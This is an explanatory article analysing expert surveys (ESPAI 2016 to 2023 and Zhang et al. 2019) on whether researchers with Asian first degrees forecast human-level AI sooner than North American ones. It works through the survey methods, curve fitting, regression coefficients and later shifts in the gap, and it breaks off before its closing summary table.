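# Do AI researchers from Asia expect human-level AI sooner than those from North America?

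## How do surveys measure when researchers expect human-level AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. There is no established method for predicting when it will arrive, so forecasters often ask AI researchers. An estimate of the arrival date, whether from one person or a group, is called a timeline. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) identifies 19 surveys that had asked for timelines, the first from 1972.

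The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project on the consequences of advanced AI, ran with collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the 2016 round, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia put human-level AI 30 years away, while those who had taken it in North America put it 74 years away. These figures come from a fairly long calculation rather than a simple average of the answers, and some of its steps can widen or narrow a gap between two groups.

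### The respondents and the definitions

The organisers invite people who have recently published at leading machine learning conferences. For the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and 21% replied. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the 2018 meetings. About 20% replied, but many skipped the forecasting questions and a few gave unusable answers, which left usable forecasts from 296 people. For the much larger 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited authors from six venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. The NeurIPS and ICML authors among them held much the same views as the full sample, so including more venues probably has little effect on comparisons with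 earlier surveys.

ESPAI uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead of AGI. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". ESPAI asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. It also asks them to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

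Zhang and colleagues used a less demanding definition than the 2016 survey for the people they newly contacted in 2019. Their version required machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They called this *human-level* machine intelligence but kept the 2016 abbreviation, "HLMI". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) returned to questions almost identical to those of 2016. The change of definition doesn't affect comparisons between regions within one survey, but it complicates comparisons of dates across surveys.

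The ESPAI organisers also asked a smaller group about the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The forecasts were much later than those for HLMI, although one would expect nearly the same date because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. In 2016, the aggregate forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and a 50% chance of full automation of labor within 122 years. In 2023, the dates for a 50% chance were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor.

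Grace and colleagues do not know why. They note that people who got the labor question had first answered questions about four specific jobs, from truck driver to AI researcher, which may have shifted their expectations. They also note that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. A regional gap measured on one question may differ in size on the other.

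### Two ways of asking

Nobody simply writes down a date. Each respondent gives three answers, in one of two formats. The *fixed-years* framing supplies the years and asks for probabilities. In the 2019 wording: "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years?", and then the same for 20 and 50 years. The *fixed-probabilities* framing supplies the probabilities and asks for years: "How many years from now will HLMI exist with 10% probability?", and then the same for 50% and 90%. (In ESPAI the last fixed-years question about HLMI concerns 40 years instead of 50. This began as a typing error in 2016, and the organisers kept it so that the rounds would match.)

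Respondents' answers depend on the question format, even though people with settled, consistent beliefs would give equivalent answers in either one. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), people asked when the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 50% (the fixed-probabilities format) gave a median answer of 40 years, while people asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years (the fixed-years format) gave a median answer of 30%. In 2023, the 50% point came at 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years for the fixed-years group, so the format alone changed the estimate by a factor of two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still lists framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

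The ESPAI organisers combine the two formats with equal weight because it is unclear which gives more accurate forecasts. They assign respondents to formats at random, so the Asian and North American groups should have roughly the same mix. In a small subgroup, the mix can still be uneven by chance, and a region with too many fixed-probabilities answers would then seem to expect HLMI sooner than it does.

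### From three answers to a group forecast

Three answers amount to three points on a graph, with years along the bottom and probability up the side. To combine people who answered about different years and different probabilities, the analysts first need a full curve for each person, showing for every future year *t* the probability *F*(*t*) that HLMI has arrived by then. They take this curve from the gamma family. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers: a *shape*, which governs whether the probability climbs from the start or stays low for a while first, and a *scale*, which stretches the curve along the time axis. The analysts choose the shape and scale by least squares, meaning that they make this sum as small as possible:

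(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

Here *p*₁ is the respondent's probability for year *t*₁, and so on for the other two points.

A curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass through all three of a respondent's points, so the fitted curve only approximates their answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and judged the typical fit acceptable, but more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. In one case, the respondent gave a 90% chance after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. However, the group forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that pass exactly through all three points.

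A gamma curve also always rises to 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never come. Grace and colleagues entered "never" answers to the 2023 fixed-probabilities questions as 100 million years.

The analysts then combine everyone's curves into one. In ESPAI, they take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. Newspapers quote the year in which this aggregate forecast crosses 50%. Zhang and colleagues had planned to use the mean too in 2019, but instead they took the median of everyone's shapes and the median of everyone's scales, and drew the gamma curve with those two values. They cited evidence that this produces more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers.

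### What one sceptic does to the average

A small example shows how far apart these methods can land. The simplest gamma curves are exponential curves, which have a shape of exactly 1. If a forecaster's median is *m* years, so that *m* is when he or she thinks the chance reaches 50%, the exponential curve is

*F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

Take three forecasters with medians of 20, 30 and 40 years. Their average probability reaches 50% when

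2^(−*t*/20) + 2^(−*t*/30) + 2^(−*t*/40) = 1.5

which happens at about 28.5 years. At that point the three of them give probabilities of 63%, 48% and 39%. The median-parameters method gives 30 years, because all three shapes are 1 and the middle scale belongs to the middle forecaster. So far it makes little difference which method one uses.

If a forecaster who says 400 years replaces the one who said 40, the average reaches 50% only at about 44 years, when the individual probabilities are 78%, 64% and 7%. The first two forecasts haven't changed, but their probabilities have to climb much higher to offset the third. The median-parameters result stays at 30 years.

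If these were two regions, the average would show a gap of roughly 16 years and the median-parameters method would show none, although two thirds of each group hold identical views. A few sceptics can therefore create much of a gap between groups. Their effect is limited, however, because a probability cannot fall below zero. Even if the third forecaster said "never", the average would still reach 50% at about 49 years. For the same reason, the exact size of the large number used to represent "never" made no difference to the 2023 results.

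The average is still defensible. If one region has more people who think HLMI is centuries away, that is a real difference of opinion, and the median-parameters method can miss it completely. Adamczewski also tried taking the median of people's probabilities in each year, but had very low confidence that this was better than the average.

The choice between the average and median parameters has also mattered less for whole samples than in the example. In the 2016 data, the year with a 50% chance of HLMI is 2061 with the average and 2058 with median parameters, and Zhang and colleagues found the two methods similarly close in 2019. The methods could still differ more within individual regions, and some respondents give very long timelines. In the 2023 fixed-probabilities data, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years and the mean was 1,310.

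Published graphs usually surround the aggregate forecast with a 95% band. Analysts make the band by drawing a new set of respondents at random from the real ones, recomputing the group curve, and repeating this thousands of times. The band shows how much the curve would vary with a different sample of researchers, not how much they disagree with each other. According to Adamczewski, an interval containing 95% of the individual curves would be far wider, covering almost the entire plot.

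### First degree as a stand-in for origin

To compare respondents by where they come from, the analysts use the region of the university where each person took a first degree, because students often take it in the country where they were born. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank that used the same method to trace the origins of leading AI researchers, calls it a "rough proxy". Zhang and colleagues warn that it may misclassify up to 20% of people.

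Random errors of this kind would tend to shrink a gap rather than create one. In the worst case, a fifth of the people assigned to each group actually belong to the other and share its views. Each measured average is then 80% one group's true average and 20% the other's, so the measured gap is 60% of the true one (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6).

Migration is a more serious limitation of the measure. Someone who took a first degree in Beijing and has worked in California for fifteen years counts as Asian. Grace and colleagues note that many of the Asian respondents in 2016 were studying or working outside Asia. The Carnegie Endowment's data record first degree, graduate school and current workplace separately. The published regional gaps are based only on where respondents took their first degree, so they cannot show what researchers now working in Asia expect.

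### Reading a gap as a ratio

Two regional curves may differ for reasons that have nothing to do with region, such as the respondents' ages or the question format they happened to get. Both the 2016 and the 2019 teams therefore also ran regressions, which estimate how timelines vary with one trait while holding the others fixed. The quantity to explain is the number of years until a person's own curve reaches 50%, or more exactly the natural logarithm of that number, which keeps answers in the thousands from swamping the rest:

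ln(years) = *a* + *b* × (1 for members of the group, 0 for everyone else) + other traits

Being in the group adds the coefficient *b* to the logarithm of the timeline, which makes members' timelines exp(*b*) times as long as those of the comparison group. A coefficient of 0 means no difference, 0.69 means twice as long, and −0.69 means half as long.

Question format affects the timelines researchers give. In the 2016 regression, the coefficient for the fixed-probabilities framing was −0.341. Since exp(−0.341) is 0.71, people who got that framing gave timelines about 29% shorter than people who got the other. The 2019 coefficient was −0.570, which makes timelines 0.57 times as long, or 43% shorter. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly describe this effect as "57% shorter", but a coefficient approximates a percentage change only when it is close to zero. The 2019 coefficient has a standard error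 of 0.195, so its 95% range is about −0.95 to −0.19, which corresponds to timelines 0.39 to 0.83 times as long.

The gap in years between two groups' forecasts can shrink while the ratio between them stays the same. If one group's forecast falls from 30 years to 10 and the other's falls from 60 to 20, the gap shrinks by two thirds, but the ratio is still two. This matters when comparing survey rounds, because timelines as a whole became much shorter between 2022 and 2023.

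Taking logarithms does not remove the influence of sceptics, either. With the three forecasters in the earlier example, an ordinary regression comparing the group that contains the 400 with the group that contains the 40 would give a coefficient of 0.77, which makes the first group's timelines 2.15 times as long. For 2016, Grace and colleagues used a robust regression, which gives outlying answers less weight. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues used an ordinary linear regression with robust standard errors, which change the margin of error but do not reduce the effect of a very long answer on the coefficient.

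## What did the 2016 survey find?

The survey behind the 30-year and 74-year figures ran online from 3 May to 28 June 2016. Grace and colleagues emailed the conference authors without mentioning the survey's topic, and 352 people replied. Of these, 82% worked in academia, and the median career length was six years. A third of respondents had given little or very little thought to when HLMI might arrive.

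The aggregate forecasts from the two regions were 44 years apart. Those from the two countries with the most respondents were slightly further apart, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

The machine learning researchers in the 2016 survey gave a median date of 2057 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh put almost the same question to other experts, and the median was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. Grace and colleagues call the difference between their result and Walsh's tiny compared with the one between Asia and North America.

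### The people behind each curve

The regional curves come from fairly few people, partly because respondents received random subsets of the questions. The Asian curve averages the answers of 68 people, the North American curve 64 and the European curve 58. Another 21 had studied in the Middle East, South America, Africa or Oceania. One person's answers can move the Asian or North American curve by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

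Of the 68 respondents in the Asian group, 36 had studied in China and 20 in India. Only 12 had studied elsewhere in Asia, so the survey can't reliably show what researchers from Japan or South Korea expected. Similarly, 53 of the 64 respondents in the North American group had studied in the United States.

Respondents did not report their own region. The questionnaire, preserved as AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, includes questions about whether people work in industry or academia and what they research, but none about nationality or education. Grace and colleagues later looked up each person's first degree on academic websites, LinkedIn and similar sources, but could not find it for everyone.

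### The regression

Grace and colleagues' regression included region, gender, citation count, seniority (years since starting a PhD) and question format. Asia is the baseline, so each region's coefficient compares that region with Asia. The last column below shows the range within 1.96 standard errors of the coefficient, converted to ratios.

| Undergraduate region | Coefficient | Standard error | Timelines relative to Asia | 95% range |
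|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1.05 | 0.21 | 2.9 times as long | 1.9 to 4.3 |
| Europe | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.7 times as long | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Middle East | −0.23 | 0.37 | 0.8 times as long | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Other | −0.27 | 0.58 | 0.8 times as long | 0.2 to 2.4 |

The ratio of 2.9 is somewhat larger than the 2.5 from dividing 74 by 30. If a handful of North Americans who thought HLMI was centuries away had produced the whole difference, this robust regression should have shown a much smaller one.

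The difference is also unlikely to be due to chance, since the North American coefficient is five times its standard error. The size of the difference is much less certain. The coefficient's range runs from North American timelines being nearly twice as long as Asian ones to more than four times as long.

Neither citations nor seniority had a detectable effect. Their coefficients were −0.10 and 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.13. The regional gap therefore doesn't come from one region having more senior or more cited respondents. Gender had no detectable effect either, but only about 5% of respondents were women, too few to learn much from the regression. The coefficient for question format was about a third the size of the one for North America.

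The regression leaves out some things that one would like to know, above all where people were working in 2016.

### Was North America the outlier?

Grace and colleagues headed their discussion of the gap "Asians Expect HLMI 44 Years Before North Americans", which makes the Asian respondents sound unusual. One could as easily say that the North Americans expected HLMI unusually late.

European timelines were 1.7 times as long as Asian ones, and North American timelines were 1.7 times as long as European ones (exp(1.05 − 0.52) = 1.7), so in terms of ratios Europe is almost exactly halfway between the two. The paper gives no standard error for the comparison between Europe and North America, but it should be about 0.2, as for the other comparisons between large groups. The difference of 0.53 on the log scale would then be roughly two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real.

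Results from the smaller regions suggest that North America was the outlier. Respondents from the Middle East and from the "other" category gave slightly shorter timelines than Asian respondents. These differences are well within the margin of error, but neither group's range reaches the North American estimate. If this pattern is real, any explanation based on something peculiar to Asia would also have to account for the similar answers from the Middle East. The pattern rests on about twenty people, though, so it is a hint at most.

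### Forecasts for particular jobs

Fewer respondents answered the questions about jobs. The table shows the number of years from 2016 until each region's aggregate forecast reaches 50%.

| Occupation | Asia | Europe | North America | North America ÷ Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 1.3 |
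| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 1.1 |
| Full automation of labor | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 1.6 |

Asian respondents gave earlier dates than North Americans in every row, but the size of the gap varied. For truck drivers, the two forecasts differed by about five months, while for retail salespeople the North American forecast was twice as long as the Asian one. The gap in years was larger for the full automation of labor than for HLMI (64 against 44), but the ratio of the North American forecast to the Asian one was smaller (1.6 against 2.5).

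The estimates for truck drivers also agreed across question formats. In the more detailed results from AI Impacts, people asked when automation would have a 50% chance of happening gave a median of 10 years, and people asked for the probability within 10 years gave a median of 50%. Self-driving vehicles were already a prominent research subject in 2016, so respondents may have drawn on the same evidence wherever they had studied, but this is a guess. The regions disagreed about retail sales, even though it is also a concrete job and Asian respondents thought it about as close to automation as truck driving.

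The wording of the general question mattered more than region. Respondents with Asian first degrees put HLMI 30 years away and the full automation of labor 104 years away, while those with North American first degrees put HLMI 74 years away. Different people apparently answered the two questions, since the questionnaire labels both as part 1 of 7. Even so, an Asian respondent asked about labor would typically have given a later date than a North American asked about HLMI. Because a change of wording can reverse the regional order, it is hard to see the HLMI figures as settled regional beliefs.

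The Asian column also contains a contradiction. The forecast for automating AI researchers is 109.0 years, but the forecast for the full automation of labor, which includes AI researchers, is 104.2. If every person's curves had been consistent, the averages would have been too, so some of the answers or fitted curves must be inconsistent. Oddly, Europeans gave the latest dates of the three groups for truck drivers and surgeons but the earliest for AI researchers.

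Small samples probably explain some of this. The paper doesn't report how many people each figure for jobs is based on. But 211 of the 352 respondents appear in the regional HLMI curves, so if nobody answered both sets of questions, at most 141 people answered the set about jobs, with fewer than about 50 in each region.

### How the dated forecasts have fared

Counting from the survey, the Asian forecast for truck drivers reached a 50% chance around August 2026, and the North American forecast will reach it around the start of 2027. For retail salespeople, the Asian forecast reached 50% in mid-2026, and the North American forecast will reach it in 2036.

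Driverless trucks now carry commercial freight. By June 2026, trucks from the American developer Aurora had driven 440,000 miles autonomously, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026), and a large carrier had agreed to buy 500 trucks that use Aurora's system. *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (FleetOwner, 2026) reports that the manufacturer that installs the system was aiming for a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026. The new trucks have cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles, according to *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026).

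The industry is still small, however. *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45* (Herger, 2026) described driverless trucks on public roads as "still a rarity" in October 2026. In September, Aurora's competitor Kodiak had not yet started its driverless long-haul service and was promising it by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026). California issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks only in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to overturn the rules that allow them (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026).

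Permits and lawsuits concern adoption, which the 2016 question told people to ignore, so the rarity of driverless trucks doesn't by itself count against the forecast. A stronger objection is that the question covered the whole occupation. Developers have concentrated on highways, but truck drivers also deal with city streets, loading docks and breakdowns. Machines can do a large part of the job on some routes, but nobody has yet demonstrated that they could do all of it better and more cheaply than people. The forecasts therefore look close, perhaps a little early. A 50% date that passes without the event is hardly an error, since that should happen half the time. The two regions gave nearly the same date, so we can't use trucks to judge which region forecasts better.

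Shop work could help show which region's forecast was more accurate, since the two dates are ten years apart. Language models can handle much of the conversation with customers, but a salesperson also fetches, arranges and folds goods. As far as is publicly known, no machine does the whole job better and more cheaply than a person. On this one question, the longer North American forecast looks better so far, though its date could still turn out to be too late.

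Nobody seems to have assessed the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts by region. The published assessments cover 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay, and combine all respondents' answers. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had achieved 10 of these tasks by February 2023, compared with about 9 implied by the forecasts. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

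Levermore also calculated that the respondents' score would have worsened to about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. Suppose the two regions had differed on these tasks by a factor of 2.5, as they did on HLMI. At least one region would then have differed from the pooled forecast by a factor of about 1.6 (the square root of 2.5), and would probably have scored noticeably worse. However, Grace and colleagues did not publish the narrow-task forecasts by region, and the truck driver figures are a reason not to assume that the gap was the same for every task.

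The 2016 respondents could have scored well without understanding where AI was heading. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same tasks and found that the 2016 forecasts were too early for six and too late for six. But the people who answered the same questions in 2022 did badly, with AI achieving nine tasks earlier than they forecast and none later. For example, they expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027, when it had already done so in 2019. Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy or a hard problem, whatever the current date. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, and a regional gap might reflect different ideas of what sounds right more than different knowledge.

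Both gradings date from 2023, and the results would be different today, especially in mathematics. The 2016 forecast was that AI would take another 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students.

### How the press reported the gap

Grace and colleagues' paper on the survey of conference authors appeared as a preprint in 2017. It was the 16th most discussed article of that year according to Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research online. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* lists 23 media reports and includes the difference between Asian and North American estimates among the details they most often emphasised.

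Some reports omitted that the survey grouped researchers by the region of their first degree. Robotics Law Journal's *Oxford AI Predictions* (2017) contrasted "North American researchers" with "researchers from Asia" and described the trait as region of origin. RTInsights' *When Machines Overtake Us* compared people from Asian countries with people "living in North American countries", although many of the Asian respondents lived outside Asia. It also attributed the gap to cultural differences and said this was what the paper meant by "inter-subject variation", which only means that individuals gave different answers. Grace and colleagues offered no explanation for the gap.

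Other commentators thought the inconsistency between answers to the two general questions was more important. In a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander did not discuss the regions and focused on the 77-year gap between the pooled forecasts for HLMI and for the full automation of labor. Alexander wrote that such a large gap made it hard to argue that AI experts had a strong opinion on the subject.

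## Did later surveys find the same gap?

In 2019, 2022 and 2023, researchers with first degrees from Asia again expected human-level AI sooner than those with first degrees from North America. The gap was probably smaller than in 2016, but it is hard to say by how much, because the later teams published far less about regions and did not always compare the same groups.

### 2019: a smaller gap with a wide margin of error

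Zhang and colleagues collected 289 forecasts of human-level machine intelligence, most of them in September and October 2019. Among the respondents whose first degree they could trace, 39% had studied in Asia, 29% in Europe and 27% in North America. If the forecasters had the same mix, about 95 had Asian first degrees and 65 had North American ones, not many more than the 68 and 64 in 2016.

They measured the regional gap with a regression. Their first model included only gender, years since the first degree, and region. North America is the baseline this time, so a ratio below 1 means that a region's researchers had shorter timelines than North Americans.

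| Undergraduate region | Coefficient | Standard error | Timelines relative to North America | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | −0.472 | 0.229 | 0.62 times as long | 0.40 to 0.98 |
| Europe | −0.207 | 0.273 | 0.81 times as long | 0.5 to 1.4 |
| Other | 0.201 | 0.658 | 1.2 times as long | 0.3 to 4.4 |

The model also implies a typical timeline of roughly 67 years for a man with a North American first degree and 42 years for a man with an Asian one. This assumes that both are of average seniority and that Zhang and colleagues measured seniority relative to the average, as the size of its standard error suggests. Both figures are longer than the 41 years implied by the pooled forecast of 2060, probably because very long answers affect the regression more.

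Europeans' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups, as they had in 2016, but the margins of error are too wide to separate them from either. The 2016 results from smaller regions had suggested that North Americans, not Asians, were the unusual group. The 2019 survey can't test this, since only about a dozen of its forecasters would have been in the "other" category.

In the main text, Zhang and colleagues describe Asian timelines as "49% shorter" and attribute this to their first model, but that model's coefficient of −0.472 makes them 38% shorter. A fuller model, which adds question format, citations, workplace, conference, familiarity with AI safety and views on the effects of human-level AI, has a coefficient of −0.495, or 39% shorter. The 49% seems to come from reading this second coefficient as a percentage, the same mistake as with question format. If Asian timelines were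 49% shorter, North American timelines would be almost twice as long, but the ratio is 1.6 in both models.

The other error concerns statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues write that only question format significantly predicted timelines in the fuller model, yet in their table the coefficient for Asia carries an asterisk for significance at the 5% level. The table is right. The coefficient is 2.15 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.03. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero.)

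The coefficient hardly changed between the two models. If Asian respondents had given shorter timelines only because more of them happened to get the fixed-probabilities questions, or because they worked in different kinds of institutions, the gap should have been smaller in the fuller model.

### How much weight can the 2019 result bear?

A regression with many variables will often produce a significant result by luck. The fuller model has 16 coefficients, so an average of 0.8 would pass the 5% test even if none of the traits mattered. In another of the team's models, for example, which covered work experience and background, the only significant predictor was whether data on a person's familiarity with AI safety were missing. The evidence for that odd effect was about as strong as the evidence for the effect of an Asian first degree.

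Holm's correction guards against such accidents. Analysts multiply the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. They stop accepting results as soon as a product exceeds 0.05. Zhang and colleagues report that none of their significant results would survive this correction, and they ask anyone who cites the results to say so. Applying it to the 16 coefficients of the fuller model gives a product of about 0.47 for Asia, far above 0.05.

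For the regional gap, though, the correction is arguably too strict. The effect of question format also fails it, with a product of about 0.056, yet few people would doubt that effect, since it appeared in all three ESPAI surveys too. The 2016 survey had already identified the regional comparison and its direction, so checking only that claim in 2019 would have taken a single test, with a *p*-value of 0.03 or 0.04.

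It would therefore be wrong to call the 2019 result a failure to replicate, but it is weak support.

### Did the gap shrink between 2016 and 2019?

The two regressions put North American timelines at 2.9 times the length of Asian ones in 2016 (95% range 1.9 to 4.3) and 1.6 times in 2019 (1.0 to 2.5). That looks like a large fall, but both estimates are imprecise. To test whether they differ, one divides the difference between the coefficients by its standard error:

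*z* = (1.05 − 0.472) / √(0.21² + 0.229²) ≈ 1.9

The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96. If the true ratio had not changed, chance would still produce a difference this large about 6% of the time. Assuming the ratio was the same in both years, the best combined estimate, which gives more weight to the more precise survey, is about 2.2, with a range of 1.6 to 3.0.

Even this comparison is inexact. The two surveys' regressions controlled for different traits, only the 2016 team gave less weight to outlying answers, and the 2019 definition was less demanding. AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own because of such changes in wording. In 2016 the ratio between the regions ranged from 1.0 for truck drivers to 2.5 for HLMI, so an easier definition could well change the gap even if researchers' views stayed the same.

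The cleanest test would follow the same people over time. Zhang and colleagues wrote again to everyone who had answered in 2016, using the original definition, and could match 49 people's forecasts. The group forecast for these 49 moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant. Only 14% of those who replied had first degrees from Asia, which suggests about seven of the 49 did, too few to show whether the regions moved closer together.

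### 2022: a gap without a published size

The 2022 survey should be the easiest to compare with the 2016 one, because it used the same questions and the same two conferences. However, the AI Impacts results page doesn't break down the 738 responses by region.

The regional result appeared three years later, in the journal version of Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It reports that respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI "significantly sooner" than those with first degrees from North America in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It gives no forecast or ratio for 2022, and the regional graph in its appendix covers only 2023.

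We can infer something about the size of the gap from the word "significantly", because a small survey can detect only a fairly large gap. In 2022, 461 people gave usable HLMI forecasts. If their regional mix and the spread of their answers were similar to those in 2019, the difference would be significant only if North American timelines were at least about 1.4 times as long as Asian ones. This threshold is rough because Grace and colleagues do not specify which test they used.

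An outsider might be able to calculate the missing figure from the anonymised data the organisers have released. This would only work if the data include each respondent's undergraduate region, which the organisers may have removed to protect anonymity.

### 2023: eleven years, but against everyone else

For 2023, Grace and colleagues report that respondents with Asian first degrees expected HLMI 11 years earlier than respondents from Europe, North America and all other regions combined. This figure is not directly comparable with the 44-year gap from 2016, which was between Asia and North America alone. North Americans had the longest timelines, so adding Europeans and others to the comparison group makes the gap smaller even if nobody's views have changed.

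The sample was much larger this time. The regional graph in the journal version covers 624 people with Asian first degrees, 499 with European ones, 414 with North American ones and 72 others. Grace and colleagues drew a curve for each group but did not state the year each one reaches 50%.

One can still estimate the two forecasts behind the 11-year gap. The pooled forecast of 24 years has to lie somewhere between them. If the two groups' curves have similar shapes, the logarithm of the pooled forecast is close to a weighted average of the logarithms of the group forecasts:

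ln(pooled) ≈ *w* × ln(Asia) + (1 − *w*) × ln(everyone else)

Here *w* is the share of respondents with Asian first degrees, 0.39. Together, the pooled figure and the 11-year gap imply forecasts of about 18 years for this group and 29 years for everyone else, or about 1.6 times as long.

The same calculation works for 2016, when the pooled forecast was 45 years, the Asian forecast was 30 and the Asian share was 0.32. It gives a forecast of about 55 years for everyone else, or 1.8 times the Asian figure. Measured the same way each time, the gap fell from about 25 years to 11, while the ratio fell only from 1.8 to 1.6.

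The gap in years shrank mostly because timelines shortened overall. Had the ratio stayed at 1.8, the gap would still have dropped to about 14 years by 2023, because the pooled forecast fell from 45 years to 24. Only about three years of the drop reflect a lower ratio, and a change that small could easily be noise, given how few people were in the 2016 sample.

For 2019, the regression coefficients and the regional mix imply that other researchers' timelines were about 1.5 times as long as those of researchers from Asia. The same calculation from the 2016 regression gives 1.9, close to the 1.8 from the group forecasts. The ratio may have fallen somewhat after 2016, but these estimates don't suggest a collapse.

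### How far apart were Asia and North America in 2023?

The gap between Asia and North America depends on when Europeans expected HLMI. If they agreed with the North Americans, the gap was also about 11 years, and North American timelines were about 1.6 times as long as Asian ones. If they were halfway between the other two groups in terms of ratios, as they were in 2016, North American timelines were about twice as long as Asian ones, which would make them roughly 35 years and the gap roughly 17. The gap was smaller than 11 years only if North Americans expected HLMI sooner than the rest of the comparison group, the opposite of the 2016 pattern.

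Grace and colleagues do report that Asian respondents expected human-level AI significantly earlier than North Americans specifically. But with more than 400 people in each group, a ratio as low as 1.2 between the two groups' forecasts would probably have been statistically significant, so this result adds little evidence about the size of the gap.

They also found no significant effect of citation count or time in the field. This is weak evidence that seniority matters less than region, because their graphs for citations and time in the field cover only 229 and 208 people, compared with 1,609 for region. A difference large enough to be obvious in the regional data could have gone unnoticed in these smaller samples.

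The added venues probably don't explain the smaller gap. The old and new groups' HLMI forecasts differed by only about three months, although two regions could in principle have shifted in opposite directions.

### A difference between groups, not a division

Researchers disagreed far more within regions than between them. Adamczewski reports that among people asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, the middle 70% of raw 2023 answers ran from 7 years to 50. That is a factor of seven, compared with the regional ratio of 1.6.

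If the logarithms of people's timelines follow a bell curve with this spread in each group, a randomly chosen Asian respondent would give an earlier date than a randomly chosen respondent from elsewhere about 64% of the time. With no regional gap, the figure would be 50%. Knowing where someone studied therefore improves a guess about their timeline only slightly.

The analyst's choices can also move the forecast by more than the regional gap. Adamczewski recommends combining the HLMI answers with those on the full automation of labor, using medians instead of averages, and fitting more flexible curves. Together these changes move the pooled 50% date from the 2023 survey from 2047 to 2073, a shift of 26 years compared with a regional gap of 11. Most of the shift presumably comes from adding the labor question.

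These recommendations do not include a split by region. Adamczewski's code is public and lets others rerun the analysis with different settings, so they could use it to compare regions if the necessary data were available. This could answer two questions that the published results leave open. One is whether a minority of sceptics accounts for the later forecasts outside Asia, in which case the gap would shrink under median aggregation. The other is whether the regions still differ on the full automation of labor, as they did in 2016, since Grace and colleagues report the 2023 regional comparison only for HLMI.

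### Has anyone measured the gap since 2023?

A limited search for researcher surveys from 2024 to 2026 found none that reported timelines by region, although a less prominent one may exist. The journal version of the ESPAI results came out in October 2025, but the survey answers in it date from 2022 and 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents newer forecasts from the eighth wave of a panel that began in the summer of 2025. Its organisers asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) when they expected AGI. The panel groups people by expertise rather than by where they studied, so it does not replace the regional comparisons in ESPAI.

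The lack of newer data matters because timelines have kept getting shorter. Grace and colleagues note that the median AGI forecast on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Metaculus users are not a sample of AI researchers and were answering a different question. But if researchers' pooled forecast also fell to about six years, and everyone else's forecast was 1.6 times as long as that of researchers from Asia, the gap would be only about three years.

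### The four surveys side by side

The gap runs in the same direction in all four surveys, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the surveys are not independent, because they all recruited from NeurIPS and ICML and used similar questions, and some people took part in more than one. A bias in who responds, or in how people answer these questions, could have affected all four.

The last column of the table gives the estimates calculated above, which make the surveys roughly comparable. These estimates have no published margins of error, and the 2019 figure also reflects a definition that is easier to meet.

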